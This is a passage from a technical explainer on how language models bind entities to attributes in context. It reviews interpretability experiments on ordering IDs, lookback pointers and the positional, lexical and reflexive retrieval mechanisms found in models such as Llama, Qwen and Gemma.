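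The model uses the second kind of information, but only for some questions. In 200 trials, the model read a text that listed six characters and had to say who came after Alice, the second. In a source text, Alice and the fourth character were swapped. Bogdan and Lindsey copied activations from the source at the sentences that follow these two characters. Those sentences were identical in both texts; only the name before them differed. The answer shifted toward the name that came after Alice in the source, and keys had a larger effect than values. This suggests that the next character's keys already hold the information that Alice came before, which is a more direct route to the answer than using ordering IDs to take Alice's rank and add one.

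This information played no role in the kind of lookup that the box task requires. When the model had to complete "The tall character is named", copying activations at the tall character's own sentence changed the answer, but copying them at the next sentence did not, even though the probe could read the trait there. The model therefore matches the query against information stored at the entity's own tokens.

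Bogdan and Lindsey also found a sentence form that causes trouble for simple codes: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by a second sentence in which Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks. The additive account explains why this is hard. If each object receives the IDs of both people, the stored vectors are

food: f(food) + b(Alice) + b(Bob)

drinks: f(drinks) + b(Bob) + b(Alice)

The two sums of IDs are identical, so they don't show which object Alice prepares unless the model also links each person to the right verb. Ranks would have the same problem. Across 400 prompts, Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance and larger open-weight models regularly made errors. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently on the difficult form, but no one has established how. They may combine person and verb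 into one code, or spread the two facts over neighbouring tokens.

### Whether rank and tag can be told apart

Rank (order in the text) and tag (a label for each pair) are indistinguishable in a list that pairs items one to one and in order. The third name and the third country have the same rank, and they would also share a tag. Feng and Steinhardt number each pair's binding ID by the pair's place in the text. In such a list, giving one pair the code of another has the same effect whether the code is a rank or a tag.

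This problem is even stronger in Li and Webb's *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (November 2026). They trained small networks from scratch on sequences of five tokens: an entity, its attribute, a second entity, its attribute, and one of the two entities again as the question. The network had to output the matching attribute. At the queried entity, they subtracted the average vector for questions about the first pair and added the average for questions about the second, or the reverse. They estimated these averages on half of the entities and tested them on the other half.

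The answer switched to the other attribute in 100% of cases, both in a transformer with GPT-2 small's architecture and in a plain network without attention. The rate fell to 44% when each token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute, and to 23% when the vocabulary had only five tokens. Li and Webb conclude that varied training data matters more than architecture for whether such codes develop.

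They call the codes binding IDs, and the swap shows that a code at the queried entity, independent of the word itself, can decide the answer. But the second pair always occupies the third and fourth tokens, so token position, rank and tag all predict the same result. Token position would be the easiest for the transformer to use, since it learned a separate vector for every position in the input.

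Even if the codes are tags, the model cannot be assigning them afresh in each text, in no fixed order. If it did, averaging over 500 texts would cancel the tags along with the content, and transplants from one text into another would fail. Both methods work, so the third group must receive roughly the same code each time. However, when Feng and Steinhardt replaced the usual IDs with mixtures that correspond to no place in the list, the model still found the right partner. Order seems to determine which code a group receives, while the lookup needs only codes that match within a group and differ between groups.

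Better evidence comes from texts where items appear in matching order but don't belong together. Dai and colleagues rewrote the box descriptions so that the objects and boxes kept their order but were unrelated, for example with an apple in one place and Box E somewhere else. The order codes of the first object and first box, the second object and second box, and so on were still strongly correlated, only slightly less than in the original text. If the codes were labels for things that belong together, this correlation should have disappeared.

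They also used uneven lists, in which seven objects were spread over two, three or five boxes. An object's code was usually closer to its own box's code than to the other boxes' codes. This result fits two explanations. The code could be a tag shared by a box and its objects, since an object and its box can have different ranks, such as the fourth object and the second box. But the code could also simply rise through the text, which would give related items similar codes because later objects belong to later boxes in these lists.

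The 2026 stories distinguish more cleanly between order in the text and a label for each pair. In one set, Dai and colleagues kept the order of relations for the first entity and shuffled it for the second and third. A mapping fitted to the original stories still predicted the indices in the shuffled ones, and a mapping fitted to the shuffled stories predicted those in the originals, with an R² of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect prediction). So a relation largely keeps the index from its first appearance, even when it later appears in a different order. Steering along the directions also changed the answers, as before.

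In another set of stories, the text gave one fact about each of the three entities before returning to the first. For example, a story might name one country each for a window, a glass and a keyboard, then a second country for the window. The indices that the researchers recovered put this fourth country with the first entity, whereas a code for the country's own rank in the text would be 4. The attribute carries its entity's code, and the order in which the entities first appeared determines that code's value. For these stories, the evidence is only that the indices can be decoded, since the steering experiments did not include them.

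| Experiment | Token place | Rank | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues: preface before the list | against | fits | fits |
| Feng and Steinhardt: moved vectors | against, at lookup | fits | fits |
| Feng and Steinhardt: mixtures of IDs | no bearing | not needed | favours |
| Dai and colleagues: steps along one direction | against, with "ah, ah" inserted | favours | fits if tags follow order |
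| Dai and colleagues: unrelated objects and boxes | no bearing | favours | against |
| Dai and colleagues: facts separated in the story | against | against an attribute's own rank | favours |
| Bogdan and Lindsey: who came after Alice | no bearing | not needed | not needed |
| Li and Webb: swapped IDs | fits | fits | fits |

Most of these results fit a label shared by the members of a group, with a value set by the order of first mention. The results with unrelated objects and boxes suggest that a model assigns such values by order even when there is nothing to bind. None of these experiments introduced the entities in one order and described them in another, for example by naming Boxes F, Q and W and then giving the contents of W, F and Q. If the code for W's object matched that of a third item, the label would come from the introduction, but if it matched that of a first item, the pointer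 would encode the order of the clauses.

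## How the query finds its match: pointer, address and payload

A code shared by the members of a group is useful only if a later token can search with it. When a question is about Box W, the last token has to turn its information about W into a query that matches the key at "leaf". The experiments on order codes mostly changed a stored code and recorded the answer, so they provide little evidence about the search itself.

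Prakash and colleagues called this search a "lookback" in their study of stories about characters and drinks. They tested it layer by layer in Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

### One reference, two copies

A lookback starts with a piece of reference information at an early token, such as the code that marks Carla as the second character in a story. Attention heads copy this information to two places. The copy at the token holding content the model may need later is the address, and the copy at the later token where that content is needed is the pointer. A head at the later token computes its query from the pointer, matches it to the key that contains the address, and copies the payload, which is the content stored alongside the address.

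The match depends on two learned matrices:

score = (W_Q r_t)·(W_K r_s)/√d

Here r_t and r_s are the residual streams at the later and earlier tokens, and W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. The pointer and the address don't have to be the same vector. They could even be orthogonal in the residual stream, as long as W_Q and W_K map them to vectors that point the same way. Comparing the raw activations at two tokens can therefore miss a match that a head detects.

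An induction head needs information copied to only one position. In the "Nathan" example, an earlier head copies the identity of the first "N" to "athan", and the second "N" can build the query from its own identity. In a lookback, the network has to copy the reference to two positions. The query at the colon after "Answer" can match the key at "coffee" only after earlier heads have written matching codes at both.

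Prakash and colleagues suggest that training produces this arrangement because a model reads a story before the question and can't work out the answer to every possible question in advance. It takes less computation to leave addresses beside content that might matter and build the pointer once the question arrives.

### Two lookbacks in the story of Bob and Carla

In one of the stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the instructions tell the model to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container's contents. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The prompt ends with the colon after "Answer", so the model has to produce "coffee" next.

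As the model processes the story, it assigns each character, container and drink an ordering ID that marks it as the first or second of its kind. Attention heads copy Carla's ID and the cup's ID to the token "coffee", which already has its own ID as the second drink. In the question, the words "Carla" and "cup" get the IDs of their earlier mentions, and attention heads copy both IDs to the colon.

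The model then performs two lookbacks. In the binding lookback, the query at the colon token matches the drink whose address contains the second character and the second container. That drink is "coffee", but attention copies only its ordering ID to the colon. In the answer lookback, the query at the colon uses this ID to find the match, and attention copies the word itself.

| Lookback | Pointer at the colon | Address at "coffee" | Payload |
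|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | second character, second container | second character, second container | ID of the second drink |
| Answer | ID of the second drink | ID of the second drink | the word "coffee" |

The drink's ID links the two lookbacks because it is the payload of the binding lookback and the pointer of the answer lookback. The binding lookback needs both the character and the container to handle questions such as "What does Carla believe the bottle contains?" The pointer for that question would combine the second character with the first container. No drink has that address, so the right answer is "unknown".

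### Which layers hold the pointer and which hold the word

The main test is the transplant, mentioned earlier, that made the model answer "beer". It uses 80 pairs of stories that the model answers correctly. The second story in each pair introduces the same characters and containers in the opposite order and has new drinks. Carla's cup therefore comes first, and the right answer is "tea" instead of "coffee". Prakash and colleagues copied the residual stream at the colon from the second story into the run on the first, one layer at a time. The answer depends on what the copied state contains:

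| Content of the copied state | Answer in the first story |
|---|---|
| the names "Carla" and "cup" | coffee |
| the place of the right drink | beer |
| the word for the right drink | tea |

The model consistently answered "beer" when the state came from layers 34 to 52, and answered "tea" in all 80 cases when it came from a layer after 56.

The second story doesn't mention beer, so the transplant can't have carried that word. It must have directed later heads in the first run to the first drink. The switch from "beer" to "tea" shows that the retrieval happens in layers 52 to 56.

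The researchers got the same results when they replaced only a small part of the state. They used the masking method of Davies and colleagues to choose a few directions, then replaced the original state's component along those directions with the component from the other story. The rest of the vector, including any other information about the first story, stayed the same.

This test can distinguish a position from a word, but it can't show that there are two lookbacks. In the second story, Carla is the first character and the cup is the first container. If the colon still held these two IDs, they would also lead to "beer" in the first story. There are also only two drinks, so "beer" is the only wrong drink the model could name.

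The evidence for a separate binding lookback comes from an experiment with two stories that had the same question and the same two sentences, in opposite order. Prakash and colleagues replaced the state at each drink with the state at the same drink in the other story, so "beer" received the codes of a second drink and "coffee" those of a first. The answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably in layers 33 to 38.

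If the model were still searching from the colon by character and container at layer 50, the swap should work just as well there. The swap's effect weakens after layer 38, which suggests that this search is over by then. But the weakening is also a problem for the account, because a drink's own ordering ID moves with its state, so the answer lookback in layers 52 to 56 should still follow the ID to the wrong drink. Something else, perhaps the token's position, may help that lookback find its word.

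A further experiment tested whether the pointer and the address really come from one source. The researchers exchanged the states of the characters and containers, so that Carla and the cup carried the codes for "first". The result depended on whether the drinks could update:

- With the states at the drinks held fixed, only the pointer changed. It now matched the old address at "beer", and the model gave that answer when the exchange took place in layers 20 to 34.
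- With the drinks free to update, the pointer and the addresses changed together. They still matched at "coffee", and the answer mostly stayed the same.

This is the best evidence that the pointer and the address are two copies of one reference. If the addresses came from somewhere else, changing the characters and containers would have broken the match in both cases.

Together, the experiments give the following timeline for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

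| Layers | Token | Information located there |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | characters and containers in the story | their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | drinks | address and payload of the binding lookback |
| by 34 | colon | IDs of the character and container in the question |
| 34–52 | colon | ID of the right drink |
| after 56 | colon | the word for the right drink |

Prakash and colleagues found signs of a third lookback when the story added that one character could see what the other did. They inserted states from such a story into a version in which the character could not see this. Replacing the states of the sentence about visibility in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing those of the question and answer tokens did so only after layer 31. Between these ranges, the answer changed only when both were replaced.

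According to the researchers, the gap arises because a new pointer can't match an old address, and an old pointer can't match a new one. However, ordinary copying spread over layers 24 to 31 could produce the same gap, because each replacement alone would then move only part of the information. This lookback may retrieve the ordering ID of the observed character, but that is also uncertain.

The main experiments gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the Qwen model also showed the two chained lookbacks in stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. In BigToM, a set of more natural stories about beliefs, the last token in Llama-3-70B-Instruct carried the pointer in layers 33 to 51 and the word itself after layer 59. But the directions that encoded the pointer differed considerably from those in the restaurant stories, so the model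 seems to reuse the procedure without one fixed code for "first" and "second" in every kind of text.

### What these transplants leave open about the query

The residual stream at the colon feeds every component that works there in later layers, so a transplanted state can change what the MLPs compute as well as a head's query. The answer "beer" shows that the state directs the model to a position, but it doesn't show which heads use the state, whether they use it in their queries, or whether an MLP has to convert it first.

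Prakash and colleagues searched the model's weights for the missing step. For each head, they measured how strongly the query matrix reads from the directions that encode the pointer, and found the strongest alignment in later layers. This shows that those heads can build queries from the pointer, but not that their attention moves when the pointer changes.

The path patching in Llama-7B came closer to showing that the query itself holds the pointer, because it changed only the queries of the Value Fetchers. But it measured only the drop in the probability of the right word, and a bad query would lower that probability wherever the attention went. To show that the query holds the pointer, researchers have to replace only the query and find that the model then reads from a specific new place.

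### "Nth item" features in multiple-choice questions

Some of the earliest evidence from queries and keys comes from a different task, answering multiple-choice questions. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, produces the letter of the right answer. Each letter comes before its answer text, so the token "B" can't hold any information about option B's text, just as "apple" can't hold the letter of its box.

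Lieberum and colleagues found a group of "correct letter" heads that attend from the last token to the letter of the correct option and copy it. To learn what directs these heads, they used path patching from earlier components to the heads at the last token and recorded where the attention went. The largest effect came from a head in layer 24 that attends to the end of the correct answer's text. This is an example of query composition, because the output of the head that finds the correct text directs other heads to the letter in front of that text.

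They then examined what the queries and keys have in common. They split each into its average over many prompts and its deviation from that average:

q·k = q̄·k̄ + q̄·δk + δq·k̄ + δq·δk

Only the last term, the product of the two deviations, contained much information about which letter was right. The researchers reduced the deviations to three dimensions, used them to compute attention patterns, and inserted those patterns into runs on other prompts. These patterns worked as well as those computed from the full queries and keys.

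In these three dimensions, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The queries pointed toward the cluster of the right answer but were more spread out, perhaps because the model was not always sure of the answer. This alignment between queries and keys is more informative than the number of dimensions, because four clusters measured from their common centre can never span more than three.

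Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the shared feature was "Nth item in a list" and changed the prompts to test this. Changing the punctuation between the options or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. The prompts also varied in length, so the same option appeared at different token positions, which partly rules out the possibility that the feature encodes token position.

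The hypothesis held up less well when the labels changed. With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to half of the loss, which is based on the probability of the right letter. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly even without intervention, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The explanation is therefore only partial. A pure code for "second item" should work whether the label is B, E or 2. In one of the main heads, the queries and keys for unusual labels pointed in roughly the usual directions but deviated less from the average. As a toy example, suppose the right option has a scaled score of 4 and the other three have 0, so the right option gets 95% of the attention. Halving the deviations of both query and key lowers its score to 1 and its share to 48%.

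Part of the code may be specific to the letters A to D. Or the model may have learned a general code but learned it best for these labels, because most lists in its training data use them.

The reduced queries and keys in this test always came from the same prompt. The test shows which part of them produces the attention pattern, but it doesn't show that a query from one prompt finds the corresponding item in another.

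### Separating order from name inside the attention score

Looking for a feature such as order by hand is difficult, because queries and keys contain many other things. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, isolated such features by comparing two kinds of query-key pairs. For order, they computed

ΔC = E[q kᵀ | same place] − E[q kᵀ | different place]

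The product q kᵀ is a table of every entry of the query multiplied by every entry of the key, and E is the average over many query-key pairs. Anything that contributes equally to matching and non-matching pairs cancels out. Singular value decomposition then splits the remaining table into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. The number of dimensions the feature occupies is the number of direction pairs needed to reproduce the table almost completely.

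Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads they had trained on artificial data with known features. The method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had room for all the features. When a head had too few dimensions, the features overlapped and the method could no longer separate them.

They then applied it to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Each prompt placed nine objects in nine boxes ("the jam is in box Z") and asked which box held a particular object. In the Llama model, nine attention heads attended to the right box often enough to study.

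In this wording the object comes before its box, so the token "Z" can store both the pair's place in the order and the name "jam". The researchers found both kinds of information in the heads' queries and keys. Order usually took up two or three dimensions and the name nine or ten. In both cases the query clusters lined up with the key clusters, as they must for a pointer to match an address.

Order is encoded in only three dimensions, so the codes for nine positions can't all be at right angles and some must overlap. Overlap weakens a pointer, as in the earlier toy calculation, so a pointer based on order alone may be too imprecise to single out one of nine boxes.

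To test whether the directions have a causal effect, Lee and colleagues swapped components between the key at the correct box and the key at another box chosen at random. Swapping either the order components or the name components moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Random directions had almost no effect.

The order directions could contain a trace of the object's name, because every question used to find them concerned the same object. The box in the matching place was therefore always the box with that object. The researchers also tested the directions on questions about other objects, which guards against this problem.

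The attention score is linear in the query, so it can also be split into a sum of three parts: one due to order, one due to the name and a remainder. In one example, the name contributed more than the order, the order part gave some weight to a wrong box, and part of the score remained unexplained.

These results narrow the gap left by the transplants. When the researchers kept the query the same and moved the matching component to a different key, attention followed it. But they didn't give a head a new query and check whether that changed the model's answer.

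### Changing the query alone

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, using the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. They showed the model a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?"

The researchers again copied activations from a source run into a target run, but they replaced queries, keys and values separately. They designed the pairs so that each kind of information would produce a different letter. For example:

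| Run | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | star, A | circle, B | heart, C | plus, D | star |
| Source | circle, W | heart, X | plus, Y | star, Z | heart |

Without an intervention, the target run gives A. If the copied activation holds the source's finished answer, the target gives X. If it holds that answer's position, panel 2, the target gives B. If it holds only the request for a heart, the target finds its own heart and gives C. If it holds the source's arrangement of shapes, the target looks in panel 4 for the star and gives D.

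Copying the whole residual stream at the final colon produced the same sequence as in the story of Bob and Carla. Up to layer 20, the answer stayed A. In layers 23 to 29, the main effect was a switch to B, which reached 78.6% of cases at layer 24. From layer 30 on, the answer was X in at least 95% of cases.

Gandikota and colleagues then searched all 1,152 heads for those whose queries, keys or values had the largest effects. They ranked the heads on one set of pairs, chose the number of heads on a second, and measured the results on 500 new pairs. The last column of the table uses the letters from the example.

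| Token | Activations replaced | Share of cases | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| shape named in the question | queries of 8 heads | 81.0% | C |
| shape named in the question | image keys read by 8 heads | 83.1% | D |
| shape named in the question | queries and image keys of both sets | 95.0% | B |
| colon | queries of 32 heads | 74.0% | B |
| colon | image values read by the same 32 heads | 93.7% | W |

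Replacing the queries redirected the model's answer in 81% of cases, but these queries mostly hold the request rather than the pointer. They specify a heart, and the target's own keys determine where the match is found. In another 8.1% of cases the answer was B, so some of the queries already held the place. The pointer results from the match between queries and keys, so replacing both reproduces the source's match between "heart" and panel 2 and moves the pointer in 95% of cases.

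The 32 heads at the colon, which Gandikota and colleagues call "gaze heads", use the pointer as the lookback account describes. Their queries determine which panel they read from, and the image values supply the letter they retrieve. Replacing only their queries made the model read the letter in panel 2 in 74% of cases, nearly as often as replacing the entire residual stream at its best layer. Replacing the queries of 32 random heads had no effect. When only the image values were replaced, the heads still read from panel 1 but retrieved W, the letter in the source's panel 1.

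In a second experiment, the researchers moved the pointer at the shape's name but held the gaze heads' queries at their original values. The model kept its original answer in 98.4% of cases. When they held the queries of random heads instead, the moved pointer still determined the answer in 86.5% of cases. The pointer therefore acts through the gaze heads' queries, which a transplant of the residual stream could not establish.

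The model can also get the letter without the gaze heads. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped these heads from reading the image, the model still answered correctly in 88.2% of cases, because tokens between the shape's name and the colon had also read the letter. Blocking both routes reduced accuracy to 2.6%.

The address in an image may also differ from the address in a list of boxes. The two images in a pair have the same panels in the same positions, and the gaze heads' queries match the image keys by position. This match could depend on location in the image, which text doesn't have, rather than on a code for order. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes a comparable experiment on text that shifts binding IDs in the queries, the keys or both, in a task where the contents change.

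## When position is not enough: pointers by name and by answer

In a story with two drinks, a positional pointer only has to pick out the first or the last. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 entity groups and found that the pointer becomes imprecise in the middle of the list. Models make up for this by also searching for the name that the question mentions, or by using a direct pointer to the answer.

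The earlier evidence for a purely positional account came from narrow tests. Feng and Steinhardt's work on binding IDs and the lookback experiments of Prakash and colleagues mostly used two or three groups and asked only about the last item in a group. The evidence was already weaker in the tests on Llama-7B, which used seven boxes. In the slides of their conference talk, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger show that models rely less on position as the number of groups grows, even though accuracy stays above 98%.

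### Three pointers to the same word

Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms, which differ in what the pointer at the last token encodes:

- **Positional:** the place of the group in the list. The model fetches the requested item from whichever group is at that place.
- **Lexical:** the name in the question. The model fetches the item bound to that name.
- **Reflexive:** the answer token itself. The model fetches that token if the text contains it, and otherwise the pointer leads nowhere.

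Signals for a name and for a position also occur in GPT-2 small, where they turn attention away from a repeated name.

In ordinary text, all three pointers lead to the same word. To separate them, the researchers wrote pairs of texts in which the same people and things appear in different combinations. One text lists what four people love and ends with the question "What does Tim love?" The other rearranges the list and ends with "What does Ann love?"

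| Place | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question about | Tim | Ann |

Without intervention, the model answers "tea" to the original text. In the second text, Ann is in the second group and the answer is "pie". The researchers copy the last token's residual stream from the run on the second text into the run on the original. There, a positional pointer to the second group retrieves "jam", a lexical pointer to Ann retrieves "ale", and a reflexive pointer to "pie" retrieves "pie", which is in the third group of the original text. If the copying has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

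### What happens in a list of twenty

The researchers used nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians at a festival. They tested Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on eight more, on subjects such as laboratory experiments, sport and Python dictionaries. In nine of the ten tasks, each group had three members, such as a person, a style of music and an instrument, and the question could be about any of them.

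In Gemma-2-2B, the last token held the pointers in layers 16 to 18 and the answer itself from layer 19 on. The main results come from transplants at layer 18. The positional pointer determined the answer almost alone when it led to the first or last of 20 groups, but in only about 20% of cases when it led to a group in the middle.

In the middle, the answer's place within its clause determined which of the other pointers the model used instead. If the answer came first, the model mostly used the reflexive pointer, and if it came last, the lexical one. If the answer was between the two other members, the model used both pointers.

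Some answers matched none of the three predictions. They mostly came from groups close to the one that the positional pointer indicated, and became rarer with distance from it. For example, a pointer to the tenth group might produce the item from the ninth or eleventh. The pointer still indicates roughly the right position, but doesn't reliably distinguish neighbouring groups.

The activations show the same problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read a group's position in the list from the residual stream. The first and last groups were easy to separate, but those in the middle overlapped, and the overlap grew with the length of the list. One likely reason is that more positions have to share the same dimensions, since Lee and colleagues found that the number of dimensions encoding order did not seem to grow with the number of entities in the prompt.

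Lists with more groups are also longer texts, so text length alone could have caused the decline. To check this, the researchers padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with filler sentences until they were as long as a list of 20. The padding changed the results slightly, but they still depended mainly on the number of groups.

The 20% figure was measured under a conflict between pointers that ordinary text never produces. When the researchers made the positional pointer agree with the lexical or the reflexive one, the model consistently named the item both pointed to. The transplants test which pointer the model follows when the three disagree, so they don't measure how many correct answers it would lose without the positional pointer.

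### When the answer comes before the name

The lexical mechanism needs an address that contains the name. In "Tim loves tea", attention can copy the name "Tim" into the representation at "tea". A query built from "Tim" in the question "What does Tim love?" can then match the key at "tea".

With the question "Who loves tea?", the answer, "Tim", now comes before "tea". The key at "Tim" therefore can't hold anything about tea, just as "apple" couldn't hold the letter of its box. A query for "tea" has nothing to match there.

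The reflexive mechanism avoids this problem with an extra step. The token "tea" attends to "Tim" and stores a pointer to it. In the question, the second "tea" attends to the first and copies the pointer, which then moves to the last token. There the pointer becomes a query that matches "Tim", and the attention head copies the name.

Attention knockout supports this account. In layers 11 to 16 of Gemma-2-2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked the last token from reading the name in the question, which reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. When they also blocked it from reading the token just after that name, accuracy fell to 8%. The pointers therefore reach the last token mostly through the name in the question, as in the Llama-7B circuit.

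The researchers next tested whether this name needs information from the list. For questions whose answer came first in its group, they blocked attention from the name in the question to its own earlier mention and the token after that. Blocking this attention in layers 8 to 12 alone reduced accuracy to 6%. For questions whose answer came last, they blocked attention from the name to every entity in the list, in every layer, and accuracy was still 90%. In that case, the name itself is enough to build the query. This block also keeps information about the group's place in the list from reaching the name, so most of these questions probably don't need a positional pointer.

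A reflexive pointer is easy to confuse with the answer because transplanting either one from the second text makes the model say "pie", the answer to the second text's question. That result would normally count as evidence that the transplant carried content. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the two by using an answer that is missing from the original text. If Ann loves cod in the second text and the original never mentions cod, the model could say "cod" if the transplant carried the word itself, but not if it carried a pointer, which needs a match in the original text.

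At the last layer before retrieval, the transplant did not make Gemma-2-2B answer "cod", but one layer later it did. If the first transplant had failed only because the model suppresses words missing from the text, the second should have failed too. The researchers also ran the original kind of transplant while blocking the last token from attending to the target word in the list. This stopped the pointer from working but had no effect once the model had fetched the word.

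When the target word was missing, the model used its positional pointer instead, and its answers were spread across the groups around the indicated position. The earlier position test in Llama-7B used two texts with different objects and letters, so lexical and reflexive pointers would have had nothing to match there either. That test could show that the model has a positional pointer, but not how much the model relies on it when all three pointers are available.

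The contents of a reflexive pointer are less clear. A pointer taken from a text where "pie" was in the second group still finds "pie" in the third group of another text, so it can't encode only a position. It must encode something about the word, in a form that works in a query but does not yet make the model output the word.

### A formula for combining the pointers

Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a simple formula to see whether the three pointers are enough to predict the model's answers. It gives every group i a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

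Y_i = w_pos·N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L]·1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R]·1{i = i_R}

The indices i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers point to. In the example with Ann and Tim, they are 2, 1 and 3. N is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on i_P, so groups near i_P also gain some score. The expression 1{i = i_L} is 1 for the lexical pointer's group and 0 for all others, and the last term works the same way. These two terms are called one-hot because each adds to the score of only one group.

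The weights w_pos, w_lex and w_ref set the strength of each pointer. There is one positional weight, but the lexical and reflexive weights have a separate value for every place in the list. The width of the bell curve, σ, also depends on the place:

σ(i_P) = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

Here n is the number of groups, and α, β and γ are fitted numbers. The fitted curve widens toward the middle of the list and narrows again toward the end.

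The width of the bell curve, σ, affects the scores. The four-person example shows this with w_pos = 5, w_lex = 1.5 and w_ref = 0.5, which are illustrative values and don't come from a fitted model. With σ = 1, the curve has a height of 0.399 at its centre, 0.242 one place away and 0.054 two places away. "Ale" scores 5 × 0.242 + 1.5 = 2.71, and "jam" scores 5 × 0.399 = 1.99. With σ = 0.5, the curve is higher at the centre and much lower elsewhere.

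| Item | Pointer that leads to it | Score, σ = 1 | Probability, σ = 1 | Score, σ = 0.5 | Probability, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale | lexical | 2.71 | 51% | 2.04 | 12% |
| jam | positional | 1.99 | 25% | 3.99 | 82% |
| pie | reflexive | 1.71 | 19% | 1.04 | 4% |
| tea | none | 0.27 | 4% | 0.00 | 2% |

The answer changes from "ale" to "jam" although all three weights stay the same. A lexical pointer can therefore determine the answer in the middle of a list because the positional pointer is less precise there, even if the lexical pointer is no stronger there than elsewhere.

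To fit the formula, the researchers made 150 transplants for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R in a list of 20 groups. They averaged the probabilities for each combination, fitted the weights to 70% of these averages, and divided the rest between validation and testing. They measured the fit with Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap.

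These scores are for Gemma-2-2B on the music task. The columns group them by whether the answer was the first, second or third member of its group.

| Version of the formula | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three pointers | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| all three, but with an exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| without the positional pointer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| without the lexical pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
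| without the reflexive pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| blurred position only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, compared with 0.44 for an exact position alone and 0.50 for a uniform guess. The score barely changes without the lexical pointer when the answer comes first, or without the reflexive pointer when the answer comes last. Both results fit the argument from the direction of attention.

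The comparison between 0.95 and 0.44 makes the positional account look worse than it is. The version with an exact position puts all its probability on one group, which the measure penalises heavily. If the model gives that group 20%, the score is only 0.39, no matter how the other 80% is spread. A blurred position alone averages 0.76, and in Qwen2.5-7B it scores between 0.78 and 0.86 on the same task. The data are clear evidence against an exact positional pointer as the only mechanism, but position is still a large part of the explanation.

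The fit also describes averages, not single answers. Suppose half of the 150 runs end in a confident "jam" and the other half in "ale", also with confidence. The average is the same as if every run gave each word a probability of 50%. A formula that fits this average can't show whether the pointers combine within one run or a different pointer determines the answer each time. For the same reason, a similarity of 0.95 doesn't mean the formula predicts 95% of answers.

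The researchers found signs that the pointers affect each other. The lexical pointer had a stronger effect when its group was close to the positional pointer's group, and a weaker effect when it was close to the reflexive pointer's group. The formula leaves out these interactions because it only adds the three terms. They seem to matter little for the averages, since replacing the bell curve with the positional distribution measured in the model raised the score to between 0.96 and 0.98.

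### Filler text and the middle of long contexts

In the main experiments, the groups followed one another directly in clauses of the same form. Gur-Arieh and colleagues first varied the wording by giving each group one of twelve phrasings, such as "is stored in" or "ended up in", and the results stayed the same. They then separated the groups with filler sentences from a set of 1,000 that mention nothing to track, such as "this is a known fact".

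In Gemma-2-2B on the box task, the mix of mechanisms changed little when filler made the text ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical pointer lost influence, and the positional pointer and its near misses gained a little. The positional pointer also became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, it carried almost no information about the first half of the list, except for the first group, but was still fairly reliable for the second half.

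The researchers suggest that this might explain why models often overlook information in the middle of a long text. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) described this effect in models answering a question from one of several documents. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the relevant document came at the beginning or end. A blurred position alone can't cause such failures, because accuracy on the lists without filler stayed above 98%. The researchers propose that models fail when the lexical pointer that normally compensates for the blur also weakens.

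The filler results only partly match the U-shape, since most of the first half was affected, not just the middle. They are closer to the results in *HELMET* (2024), where models given texts of up to 128,000 tokens recalled recent information best and often recalled facts from the middle better than facts from the start. Gemma 2's design may also contribute to the weak first half. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) reports that in half of the model's layers, a token can read back only 4,096 tokens. In a text of 10,000 tokens, a token at the end can't read the first half in these layers.

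More recent work shows that the effect depends strongly on the task:

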